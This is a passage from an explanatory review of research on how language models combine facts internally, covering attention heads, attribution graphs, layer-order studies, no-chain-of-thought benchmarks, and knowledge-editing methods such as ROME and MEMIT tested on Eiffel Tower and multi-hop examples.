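To find out how the model then selects one fact, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to particular tokens over a range of layers. Blocking the words of the request, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at later layers. The final position seems to collect the request before using it to retrieve a fact from the subject's name. On 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector to the final position whose top word was the right answer. That word ranked only about 1,000th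 on average in the state that attention was reading from, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word.

On the Eiffel Tower prompt, enrichment would add both Paris and France at "Tower", and attention could extract France from there without using Paris. But enrichment takes many layers, so one MLP could write Paris at "Tower" and a later MLP could read Paris and add France there. Removing ten MLPs at once can't distinguish this chain from separate retrieval of Paris and France.

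Later research has kept the enrichment stage but added detail about what follows it. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that the researchers who developed back attention found four stages even in questions that need only one fact. The model enriches and extracts information about the entity, then does the same for the relation.

### Contributions that add up

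Attention also turns out to be less selective than the account by Geva and colleagues suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts in Pythia-2.8b, another small open model. One of them was "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". The model gave these ranks to some of the possible next words:

| Word | Rank |
|---|---|
| France | 1 |
| Belgium | 2 |
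| Paris | 3 |
| Europe | 13 |
| China | 14 |
| Germany | 15 |
| Seine River | 348 |

Separate parts of the model promote words that fit the landmark and words that fit the request. Paris therefore scores highly because the tower is there, even though it isn't a country. Belgium also scores highly because it is a country, despite having nothing to do with the tower.

Chughtai and colleagues identified these parts by measuring how much each attention head directly raises a word's score and which tokens that contribution comes from. Subject heads attend to the name and promote facts about it, including facts irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to words such as "country of" and promote many countries, almost regardless of the name. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position also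 promote countries in general.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "France" and "Paris", while the relation heads and MLPs add 3 to "France" and "Belgium". The totals are then 5 for France, 3 for Belgium and 2 for Paris. Each source alone produces a tie, but their sum ranks France first. Chughtai and colleagues call this additive recall and suggest that models tend to use it because it needs fewer successive steps.

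A subject head in layer 17 promotes a place's country, currency and cities together. If this head sends both Paris and France to the final position, features for both could become active there without either causing the other. This is some of the most direct evidence for parallel activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt, but it covers only the last step, into the final position. The measurements don't show how France got into the state that the head reads, and nobody removed Paris to test whether France would remain active. The heads also tend to read and write Paris and France together, which suggests that the two directions overlap. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, so subject heads and relation heads may be less independent there.

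### Michael Jordan and 36 + 59

Attribution graphs show a similar division between features. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65% probability. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football".

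Suppressing either the sport group or the Jordan group had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other group, so the two groups work largely in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features, which come between Jordan and the answer, also had a large effect on the answer, so the route from Jordan to the answer seems to be a chain.

The two groups may be less separate than this experiment suggests, because it held attention patterns fixed. In the account by Geva and colleagues, the request directs attention, which affects which fact the model retrieves.

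The second case is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Other paths estimate the sum with varying precision, and one gives about 92. The paths then feed into features for a sum ending in 95, and the model answers "95".

Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the feature for a number ending in 6, which suppressed the last-digit path but left the size estimates mostly intact. The model confidently answered "98", as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Inhibiting the feature for 9 gave "91", although the same logic predicts "92". Inhibiting the features for the approximate size of each number suppressed the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

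Each of these paths also needs an intermediate step, for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y directly receives a sum of separate contributions from each:

f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b

It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active whenever f is above zero, where f adds a separate contribution from each number. Then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides add the same four contributions. The feature has to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. The right side is then positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. The graph contains features that supply the missing step, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The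 last-digit path and the size path run in parallel, but each is a chain of at least two steps.

Whether features are parallel therefore depends on which ones a researcher compares. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the features for the tower and for the request for a country are probably parallel, like those for Jordan and "sport". The features for Paris and France could still form a chain that starts from the tower feature.

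### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a question in steps, the bridge should become active before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset built to test whether edits to a model's facts carry over to related questions. The main analysis includes only questions where the model answered the full question and each of its steps correctly.

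The researchers used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became readable, both at the last token of the subject's name and at the last token of the question. On two-hop questions, the averages look like a chain, with the bridge readable before the answer. In Llama, the bridge first became readable at the end of the subject's name at layer 4.6, and the answer at the end of the question at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the final answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at 5.6. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions still came later on average than the first bridge, at layer 9.5 compared with 5.4.

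The averages hide a lot of variation. For Llama, the researchers also counted individual questions where both the first bridge and the final answer were readable somewhere:

| Hops | Questions | Answer readable first | Answer readable first or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

The answer therefore comes first on more than a third of two-hop questions, even though the averages show no inversion there.

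These early readings may partly reflect chance. In shallow layers, Patchscopes can produce random output that includes common entities such as countries and cities. Because the analysis records the earliest layer at which an entity appears, one chance match is enough to produce a very early reading. When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the answer still appeared before the bridge on Llama's four-hop questions, but under one version of this filter the gap shrank to layer 5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the bridge. Relation heads like those in Pythia may also cause false matches. If a question asks for a continent, the state at its last token may promote every continent, including the right one, before the model has computed anything about the subject.

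*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the results with a recall-and-extract account that builds on the work of Geva and colleagues. MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's name, layer by layer, which the researchers call vertical recall. At later tokens, the surrounding words can also make the final answer likely before the model has found every bridge, which they call horizontal recall. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the answer from whatever the model has retrieved. The probability of the right answer is roughly

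P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × (product of the success rates of all steps) + P(direct) × (success rate of direct recall) + other routes

P(chain) and P(direct) are the weights of the two routes. As an invented example, suppose each has a weight of 0.5, each step of the chain succeeds 80% of the time, and direct recall succeeds 40% of the time. On a two-hop question, the chain contributes 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 and direct recall contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. On a four-hop question, the chain's contribution falls to 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.20, while direct recall still contributes 0.20 if it is equally reliable. Direct recall therefore contributes a larger share on longer questions, which is consistent with the rise in inversions.

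This account also offers another explanation for why back-patching works. Back-patching corrects wrong answers by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. This may strengthen direct recall of the answer rather than give the model more layers to complete the second step.

An early answer signal may not affect the model's output, because the chain could produce the answer again at a later layer and the final layers might use only that later signal. To test for an effect, the researchers ran each question normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's embedding. They copied one activation at a time from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

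In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the last few tokens of the question did more damage than corrupting those at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, corrupting the last few tokens did much less damage than corrupting the subject. So Llama, the model whose averages show the clearest inversion, seems to depend less on its early activations at the end of the question. The researchers suggest that the early signal works like an intuition, which influences the answer more in weaker models and on harder questions.

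Even the GPT-J result doesn't show that the early answer signal matters, because the noise affects everything in the activation that depends on the subject, including any representation of the subject or of a bridge. A more specific test would replace only the answer's direction in the early layers, leave any bridge representation intact, and check whether the output changes.

### Right answers without the bridge

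A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without working through the intermediate steps. For example, one question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended method is to find her birth year first, but the answer is the United States and she is American, so a model that associates her with that country will answer correctly without finding the year. This is a shortcut, like the direct connection from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In mediation analysis, it is a direct effect.

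Shortcuts can inflate scores. Pan and colleagues report that removing them lowers performance by nearly a factor of three. They also describe Patchscopes experiments in which models represented the bridge when they reasoned through it but not on questions prone to shortcuts. However, being able to read the bridge from a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SOCRATES, to measure reasoning without this problem. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training data, as "Dallas" and "Austin" surely have. They also removed cases where a model could guess a common answer or succeed through a partial match. The best models could still combine the two facts 80% of the time when the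 bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

The result for countries is hard to explain by shortcuts and suggests that these models can reason through an unstated country. It doesn't show that they do so on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which this filter would exclude.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) excluded shortcuts another way, by fine-tuning models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but scored no better than chance when they had to combine two facts without writing out the steps. Together with the results for countries, this suggests that a model's ability to chain facts depends on which facts they are and how it learned them.

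### Skipping whole layers

In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that they could remove almost any single layer from a residual image-recognition network with little loss of accuracy. A residual network adds each layer's output to a running sum, as a transformer does. If the network worked in long chains, removing a layer should have disrupted the layers that depended on it. They explained that such a network contains many routes of different lengths. A network with two layers has four routes from input to output, as in the path-patching formula, and one with n layers has 2ⁿ, of which removing one layer breaks only half.

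Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied a more informative test to Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time, let the rest of the model run and measured how much each later layer's output changed. If a layer normally adds the vector d to the residual stream and adds d′ after the skip, the change is

‖d − d′‖ / ‖d‖

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers and measured how much later layers changed. They took the largest change across ten maths problems, so that a dependence that matters only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction about as much, but it changed later layers much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly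 refines the current prediction, in steps that depend little on one another.

In a second test, they removed a layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the change spread further. This applies the handoff test to whole layers. They found strong direct dependence between a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart, so chains between layers do exist but are limited to particular pairs.

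Csordás and colleagues also expected that if models solve questions in sequence, questions with more steps would use more layers. But the average depth of the layers that mattered did not increase with the number of hops in MQuAKE questions or with the difficulty of maths problems. In a simple arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers needed for later steps did not stay important for longer than the others. In the Claude Opus 4.5 arithmetic example, by contrast, the intermediate results affected the answer at successively deeper layers. Both findings may be right, since the models and methods differ.

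Whole-layer measurements are too coarse to rule out a chain from Paris to France. Suppose a layer writes 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another, and skipping an earlier layer removes only the France feature. The layer's output then changes by 1/√100, or 10%, so the two layers look nearly independent even though France depended entirely on the earlier one. A short chain could also fit within the first half of the network, where layers depend on one another. But the results make it less likely that Paris and France are part of a long chain that extends through the late layers.

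Models can learn to use more depth when a task requires it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. These requirements may help explain why models trained on ordinary text rely so much on stored associations.

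### Multi-step answers from newer models

Most of the experiments on parallel recall used small or older models. Newer models are much better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested several of them in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, using questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning written reasoning.) He chose questions with unrelated steps and many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

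| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The figures for Gemini are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning directly. He counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but he may have missed some hidden reasoning.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. The extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but information still passes through the same number of layers, so the improvement can't come from a longer chain of layers. The model might instead retrieve the same facts several times in parallel, which would give it more chances to find the bridge early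 enough.

Greenblatt also compared parallel and sequential recall more directly. In one set of questions, models had to recall two numbers, such as a person's age at death and an element's atomic number, and add them. In another, they also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts and name the element | 7.3% | 36.0% |

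Both models can recall two facts in parallel and combine them, but they score much lower when they must then use the result to look up another fact. The size of the drop depends on the task. When Greenblatt compared adding N facts with answering an N-hop question, the advantage of parallel recall was smaller than he had expected.

Sequential steps are much easier when the prompt supplies the facts. When the prompt included a table of possible answers for each step and repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. This result and the back-patching experiments suggest that the main difficulty is retrieving the second fact from the model's weights.

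OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In September 2026, Subramani informally compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, telling both models to answer immediately and checking that they used no reasoning tokens. One group of questions starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The models have to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions differ in how directly they identify the city.

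| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with each added step, as a chain would explain. If the model jumped straight from the last part of the question to the answer, the way the question describes Ulm should affect its accuracy less. But longer questions are also harder to parse, and with 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 62% and 70% could be chance.

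The improvement extends beyond factual questions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) tested 14 models up to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. This length had doubled roughly every year since 2019 and would reach about 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continues. Subramani cites early indications that Astra has already reached 30 minutes. These figures measure how much a model can do without written reasoning. A task that takes a person three minutes might consist of many small steps that a model can perform in parallel.

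Subramani suspects that Astra's advantage on multi-hop questions comes from looping, in which a model passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than to looping, and Raschka, who has explained looped transformers, treats parts of Astra's design as rumour. If Astra does loop, a bridge computed late in the first pass could, on the second pass, reach the layers that store the next fact, much as in back-patching.

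## Changing or teaching a fact and checking what follows from it

A feature swap changes one run of a model but not its weights. Researchers can also edit the weights so that the model recalls a different fact on every later prompt, and then check which other answers change. The best-known edit of this kind makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* to demonstrate a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

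The tower's country should then change to Italy if the model infers the country from the city (a chain), but stay France if the model stores the city and the country as separate facts (parallel storage).

### Locating a fact

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a type of activation patching. For a prompt such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", which the model completes with "soccer", it works as follows:

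1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and token.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of the name and run the prompt again, so that the model no longer predicts "soccer".
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring one saved hidden state each time, and measure how far the probability of "soccer" recovers.

Across 1,000 factual statements, restoring a state had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in late layers, where the model is about to produce the answer, and at the last token of the subject's name in much earlier layers. When Meng and colleagues also froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their noisy state, restoring a low layer had much less effect, but restoring a higher layer still worked. This suggests that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues later described.

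Like any patch that copies a whole hidden state, a trace of the Eiffel Tower prompt would not show whether Paris led to France.

### Rewriting one matrix

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns the input into neuron activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the output. Meng and colleagues treat the activations as a key k that identifies the subject, and the output as a value v that holds facts about it, so v = Wk. ROME changes W in one layer so that the tower's key produces a new value.

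For the key, k\*, they average the neuron activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over about 50 short texts that end with the name. For the value, v\*, they search for an output vector that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that it still treats the tower as the same sort of thing. The new matrix is

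W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Other keys change in proportion to their overlap with k\*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a Louvre key with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the tower's key would receive 10% of the change (an invented figure).

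After an edit, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) preferred the new answer to the old one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For related subjects whose answers should not change, such as other sights in Paris, it preferred the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the larger GPT-J described the journey from Berlin to the tower as a train ride to Rome.

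### Is the tower now in Italy?

*But is it really in Rome*, an independent investigation of ROME, mentions an edited model that put the Eiffel Tower opposite St Peter's Basilica in "Rome, Italy". The word "Italy" is only weak evidence for a chain, because the model can read the "Rome" it has just written and continue with "Italy", as it would in any other sentence. A better test would ask which country the tower is in and require an immediate answer.

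*Circuit-Diff* makes the same edit in Gemma 2 2B using MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits several layers, and compares attribution graphs from before and after. New features appear at the last token of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, within the range of edited layers. The layer 17 feature that promotes "Italy" also appears at the tower's name, after those layers, as it would if the model derived Italy from Rome. Other new features concern Roman mythology and the papacy, although the edit targeted only the word "Rome".

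However, the edit itself may have added information about Italy along with Rome. The search for v\* can return any vector that makes "Rome" likely, and a vector that also points towards Italy could work well because the output vectors of cities and their countries overlap so much. The transcoder also came from the unedited model and described the edited one less well. Its replacement score was only 0.49 on the edited prompt, and the median drop across edited prompts was about 0.3. To find out whether the Italy feature depends on the Rome features, a researcher would have to suppress the Rome features in the edited model and see whether the Italy feature disappears.

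A researcher can also edit the second link by changing the country of Paris to Italy, then ask the model which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The model should answer "Italy" if it first recalls the tower's city and then that city's country, and "France" if it stores the tower's country separately. This edit doesn't write to the tower's own key, so it is less likely to associate the tower with Italy directly.

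### Testing the consequences of many edits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of edit in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 facts recently added to the Wikidata database, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. They counted a question only if the edit had succeeded and the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. The table gives accuracy on GPT-2 XL for three of their six tests. MEND, the first method, trains a separate network to produce the weight changes.

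| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the edit with a fact about the new object (move the tower, ask for its country) | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Reach the edited fact from another subject (change the country of Paris, ask about the tower) | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Keep unrelated facts about the same subject | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The first two rows show that most consequences did not follow. The third row covers facts that the model knew before the edit and that should have stayed the same, but the model lost more than 60% of them. An edit that does this much damage can also break a chain linking a fact to its consequences, which suggests a reason for the failures other than parallel storage.

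The wrong answers support this explanation. If the model stored the tower's country separately, it should keep answering "France". Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures of ROME on each of three models:

| Model | Old answer | No real answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

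Only about a quarter of the failures repeated the old answer. The share may be higher for questions whose answer should change, since the sample could also include tests where the old answer is correct and therefore doesn't count as a failure. Even so, most failures don't look like cases where the second fact stayed the same.

Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This scored more than 10 percentage points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. The models could therefore infer many of the fact's consequences when the prompt stated it.

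In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) used longer chains of two to four facts, each of which GPT-J could recall on its own. They changed one or more facts in a chain, asked a question about the whole chain in three wordings, and counted the model as correct if it got any of them right.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | Multi-hop questions, written reasoning |
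|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code a fact instead of integrating it with the rest of the model's knowledge. The last column makes it harder to draw conclusions about connections inside the model. A model that writes out the intermediate answers doesn't need to link the steps internally, because it can read each answer as text before it takes the next step. Yet after a ROME edit, GPT-J still scored only half as well with written reasoning as it had before the edit. Much of the failure must therefore have a cause other than missing connections between layers.

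An edited model can also answer correctly without combining the edited facts. One MQuAKE question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The edits change the creator to James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow, and move the university to Beijing. The right answer is then "Beijing", which is also the target of the second edit, so a model that had only become more likely to produce "Beijing" would pass. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that in a revised version of the benchmark, answers always appear word for word in the injected facts, and it uses other data for that reason. It trains a network to make weight changes whose effects spread to related questions. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, it edits layers 4 to 15, whereas MEND's standard setting covers only layers 10 to 12.

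### Why failed edits are weak evidence for parallel storage

Like a feature swap, an edit can be made at too late a layer to change what follows from the fact. ROME worked best at around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, and an edit there would not remove "France" if the model had already retrieved it from Paris in an earlier layer. Causal tracing doesn't solve this problem because it does not reliably identify the best layer to edit, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023.

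He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured how much the layer matters by making ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J. Each edit changed either the first or the second fact needed to answer a two-hop question. In the table, "recall" is how often the model gave the edited fact when asked a reworded question about that fact alone.

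| Edited layer | First fact: recall | First fact: two-hop accuracy | Second fact: recall | Second fact: two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Edits to the first fact work better in early layers, but this may be partly because late edits are harder to recall. The second fact is more informative because editing it at layer 20 instead of layer 5 makes the model recall it much less often but use it in two-hop questions more than twice as often. We would expect this from a chain, because the bridge entity would reach the later layers and a second fact stored at layer 5 would come too early to be used. If the model looked up the final answer directly from the start of the question, there would be no obvious reason for the later edit to work better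 on two-hop questions.

Writing the same second fact into six layers raised two-hop accuracy to 39.8%, presumably because one of the copies was often in the right layer. It also severely damaged the model. On a separate test, only 17% of related subjects kept their correct answers, compared with 76% after a single edit at layer 5, and the model's text became repetitive.

An edit may also work only when the prompt refers to the subject in a certain way. *But is it really in Rome* found that the Eiffel Tower edit had no effect unless the prompt named the tower. When the prompt described a famous sight in Rome, the model still wrote about the Colosseum. Another edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt used her name, but French when it identified her through one of her films.

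The second result suggests parallel storage, with one route from the film and another from the name, but it could also arise because ROME takes its key from texts that contain the written name. If the film leads the model to an internal representation of Darrieux that produces a different key, the edit will not apply to it, even if the unedited model used a chain through that representation. The edit that changes the country of Paris has the same weakness, because a Paris feature that the model activates at "Tower" may not match the key for the written word "Paris".

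Some failures probably come from direct routes. According to Pan and colleagues, Ju and other researchers in 2024 traced many failed multi-hop edits to neurons that link the first entity straight to the final answer. If a model had such a link from the Eiffel Tower to France, editing the tower's city would leave that link in place. Researchers have to find the link before they can attribute a failure to it, because a wrong answer alone is not enough evidence.

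### Teaching a model invented facts

Editing a fact has to overcome what the model already knows. Teaching invented facts avoids this problem and rules out shortcuts the model learned beforehand. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 sets of facts about fictional people. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

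For 450 sets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the individual facts, each in 30 wordings. All four models learned these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but when they answered immediately, they were no more accurate than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the right city was about as probable as a randomly chosen one, so these two had not made even partial progress.

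Balesni and colleagues first suspected that the model stored the facts in the wrong order. If training placed each fact at a random depth, the first would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. To enforce the right order, they trained the first facts into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also trained the hidden state at layer 10 to represent the bridge, here Hay, whenever a question described her as Russ's spouse. The model learned this for the training questions but not for new ones.

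Llama did answer some questions correctly without written reasoning when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt supplied them, along with ten irrelevant sets of facts, in place of training. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a document mentioning Russ, Hay and Showing together also trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. Success after such training may therefore come from that direct association.

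The strongest evidence for a chain comes from combining one invented fact with one real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No text connects this person with Scala's creator, so the model has to use Scala as an intermediate step. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, well above chance. It gave the real fact correctly only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

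Balesni and colleagues don't know why having one real fact helps so much. They suspect that models fail on two invented facts because they represent the bridge entity differently as an output and as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but retrieving her birthplace requires Hay as an input. A real entity such as Scala appears as both throughout the original training data, which may make its representations easier to connect. The model may also have stored the real fact at several depths, like the repeated copies in GPT-J.

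*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports the idea of two roles. On 213 two-hop questions for each of three models, ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier editing method, CaKE, both gave about 30% accuracy. Both methods trained the model on the new fact, but in Qwen2.5 neither moved the hidden state at the bridge's position closer to the new entity. A new method, LEGIBLE, writes the bridge in the form that the second step reads. It shifted the hidden state towards the new entity from layer 8 onwards, and the edited model was more accurate than the unedited model had been on the same chains with its original knowledge. Many of the earlier failures therefore seem to come from how the methods wrote the fact, since the models could use the bridge once it was written in that form.

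### How training produces a two-step circuit

A model that reads both facts in its prompt doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights, but it still has to learn to connect them. Pan and colleagues report that when the prompt also contains irrelevant facts, pretrained models tend to guess among the plausible answers. A small amount of fine-tuning can replace this guessing with a sequential search. A three-layer transformer trained from scratch on such problems switched abruptly from random guessing to a chain of steps, in which the early layers retrieve the bridge and the model then uses it to find the answer.

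For facts stored in the weights, the change can take much longer. In 2024, Wang and co-workers (not the group that introduced path patching) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the models first memorised the conclusions. Long after the models had fitted the training data, a circuit that combines the facts replaced the memorised answers gradually, and the models began to answer new questions. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

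The speed of the change depended on the ratio of conclusions to individual facts in the training data. As the number of conclusions grows, a circuit that derives them all from the same facts becomes more efficient than memorising each one, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours that circuit. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, each bridge appears in two individual facts and at most one conclusion, so the ratio is at most 0.5. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too low to make a model learn the two-step method. Ordinary text may have the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that it often contains too few connected facts to trigger the change, and that adding synthetic conclusions can help.

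Even after grokking, the circuit does not work for every fact. Ye and co-workers found in 2025 that small transformers first generalised to new combinations of facts that had been used to reach conclusions in training, and only later, and less completely, to facts that had not. They still had difficulty when one of these unused facts was needed for the second step. The order of the layers probably explains this. If a fact appears in training only on its own, the model can store it in early layers and still answer every training question about it. Training pushes the model to make the fact available in later layers, where a bridge arrives, only if some training questions reach the fact through a bridge.

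The fact that Paris is in France probably meets this condition, because ordinary text mentions so many people, buildings and events in Paris together with France. The same text also gives the model a direct association between the Eiffel Tower and France. A researcher could separate this direct route from the route through Paris by inventing a building with a name that doesn't sound French, teaching a model only that the building is in Paris, and asking which country it is in. If the model answered correctly more often than chance, it would have to be going through Paris, although it might still use the direct route for the Eiffel Tower.
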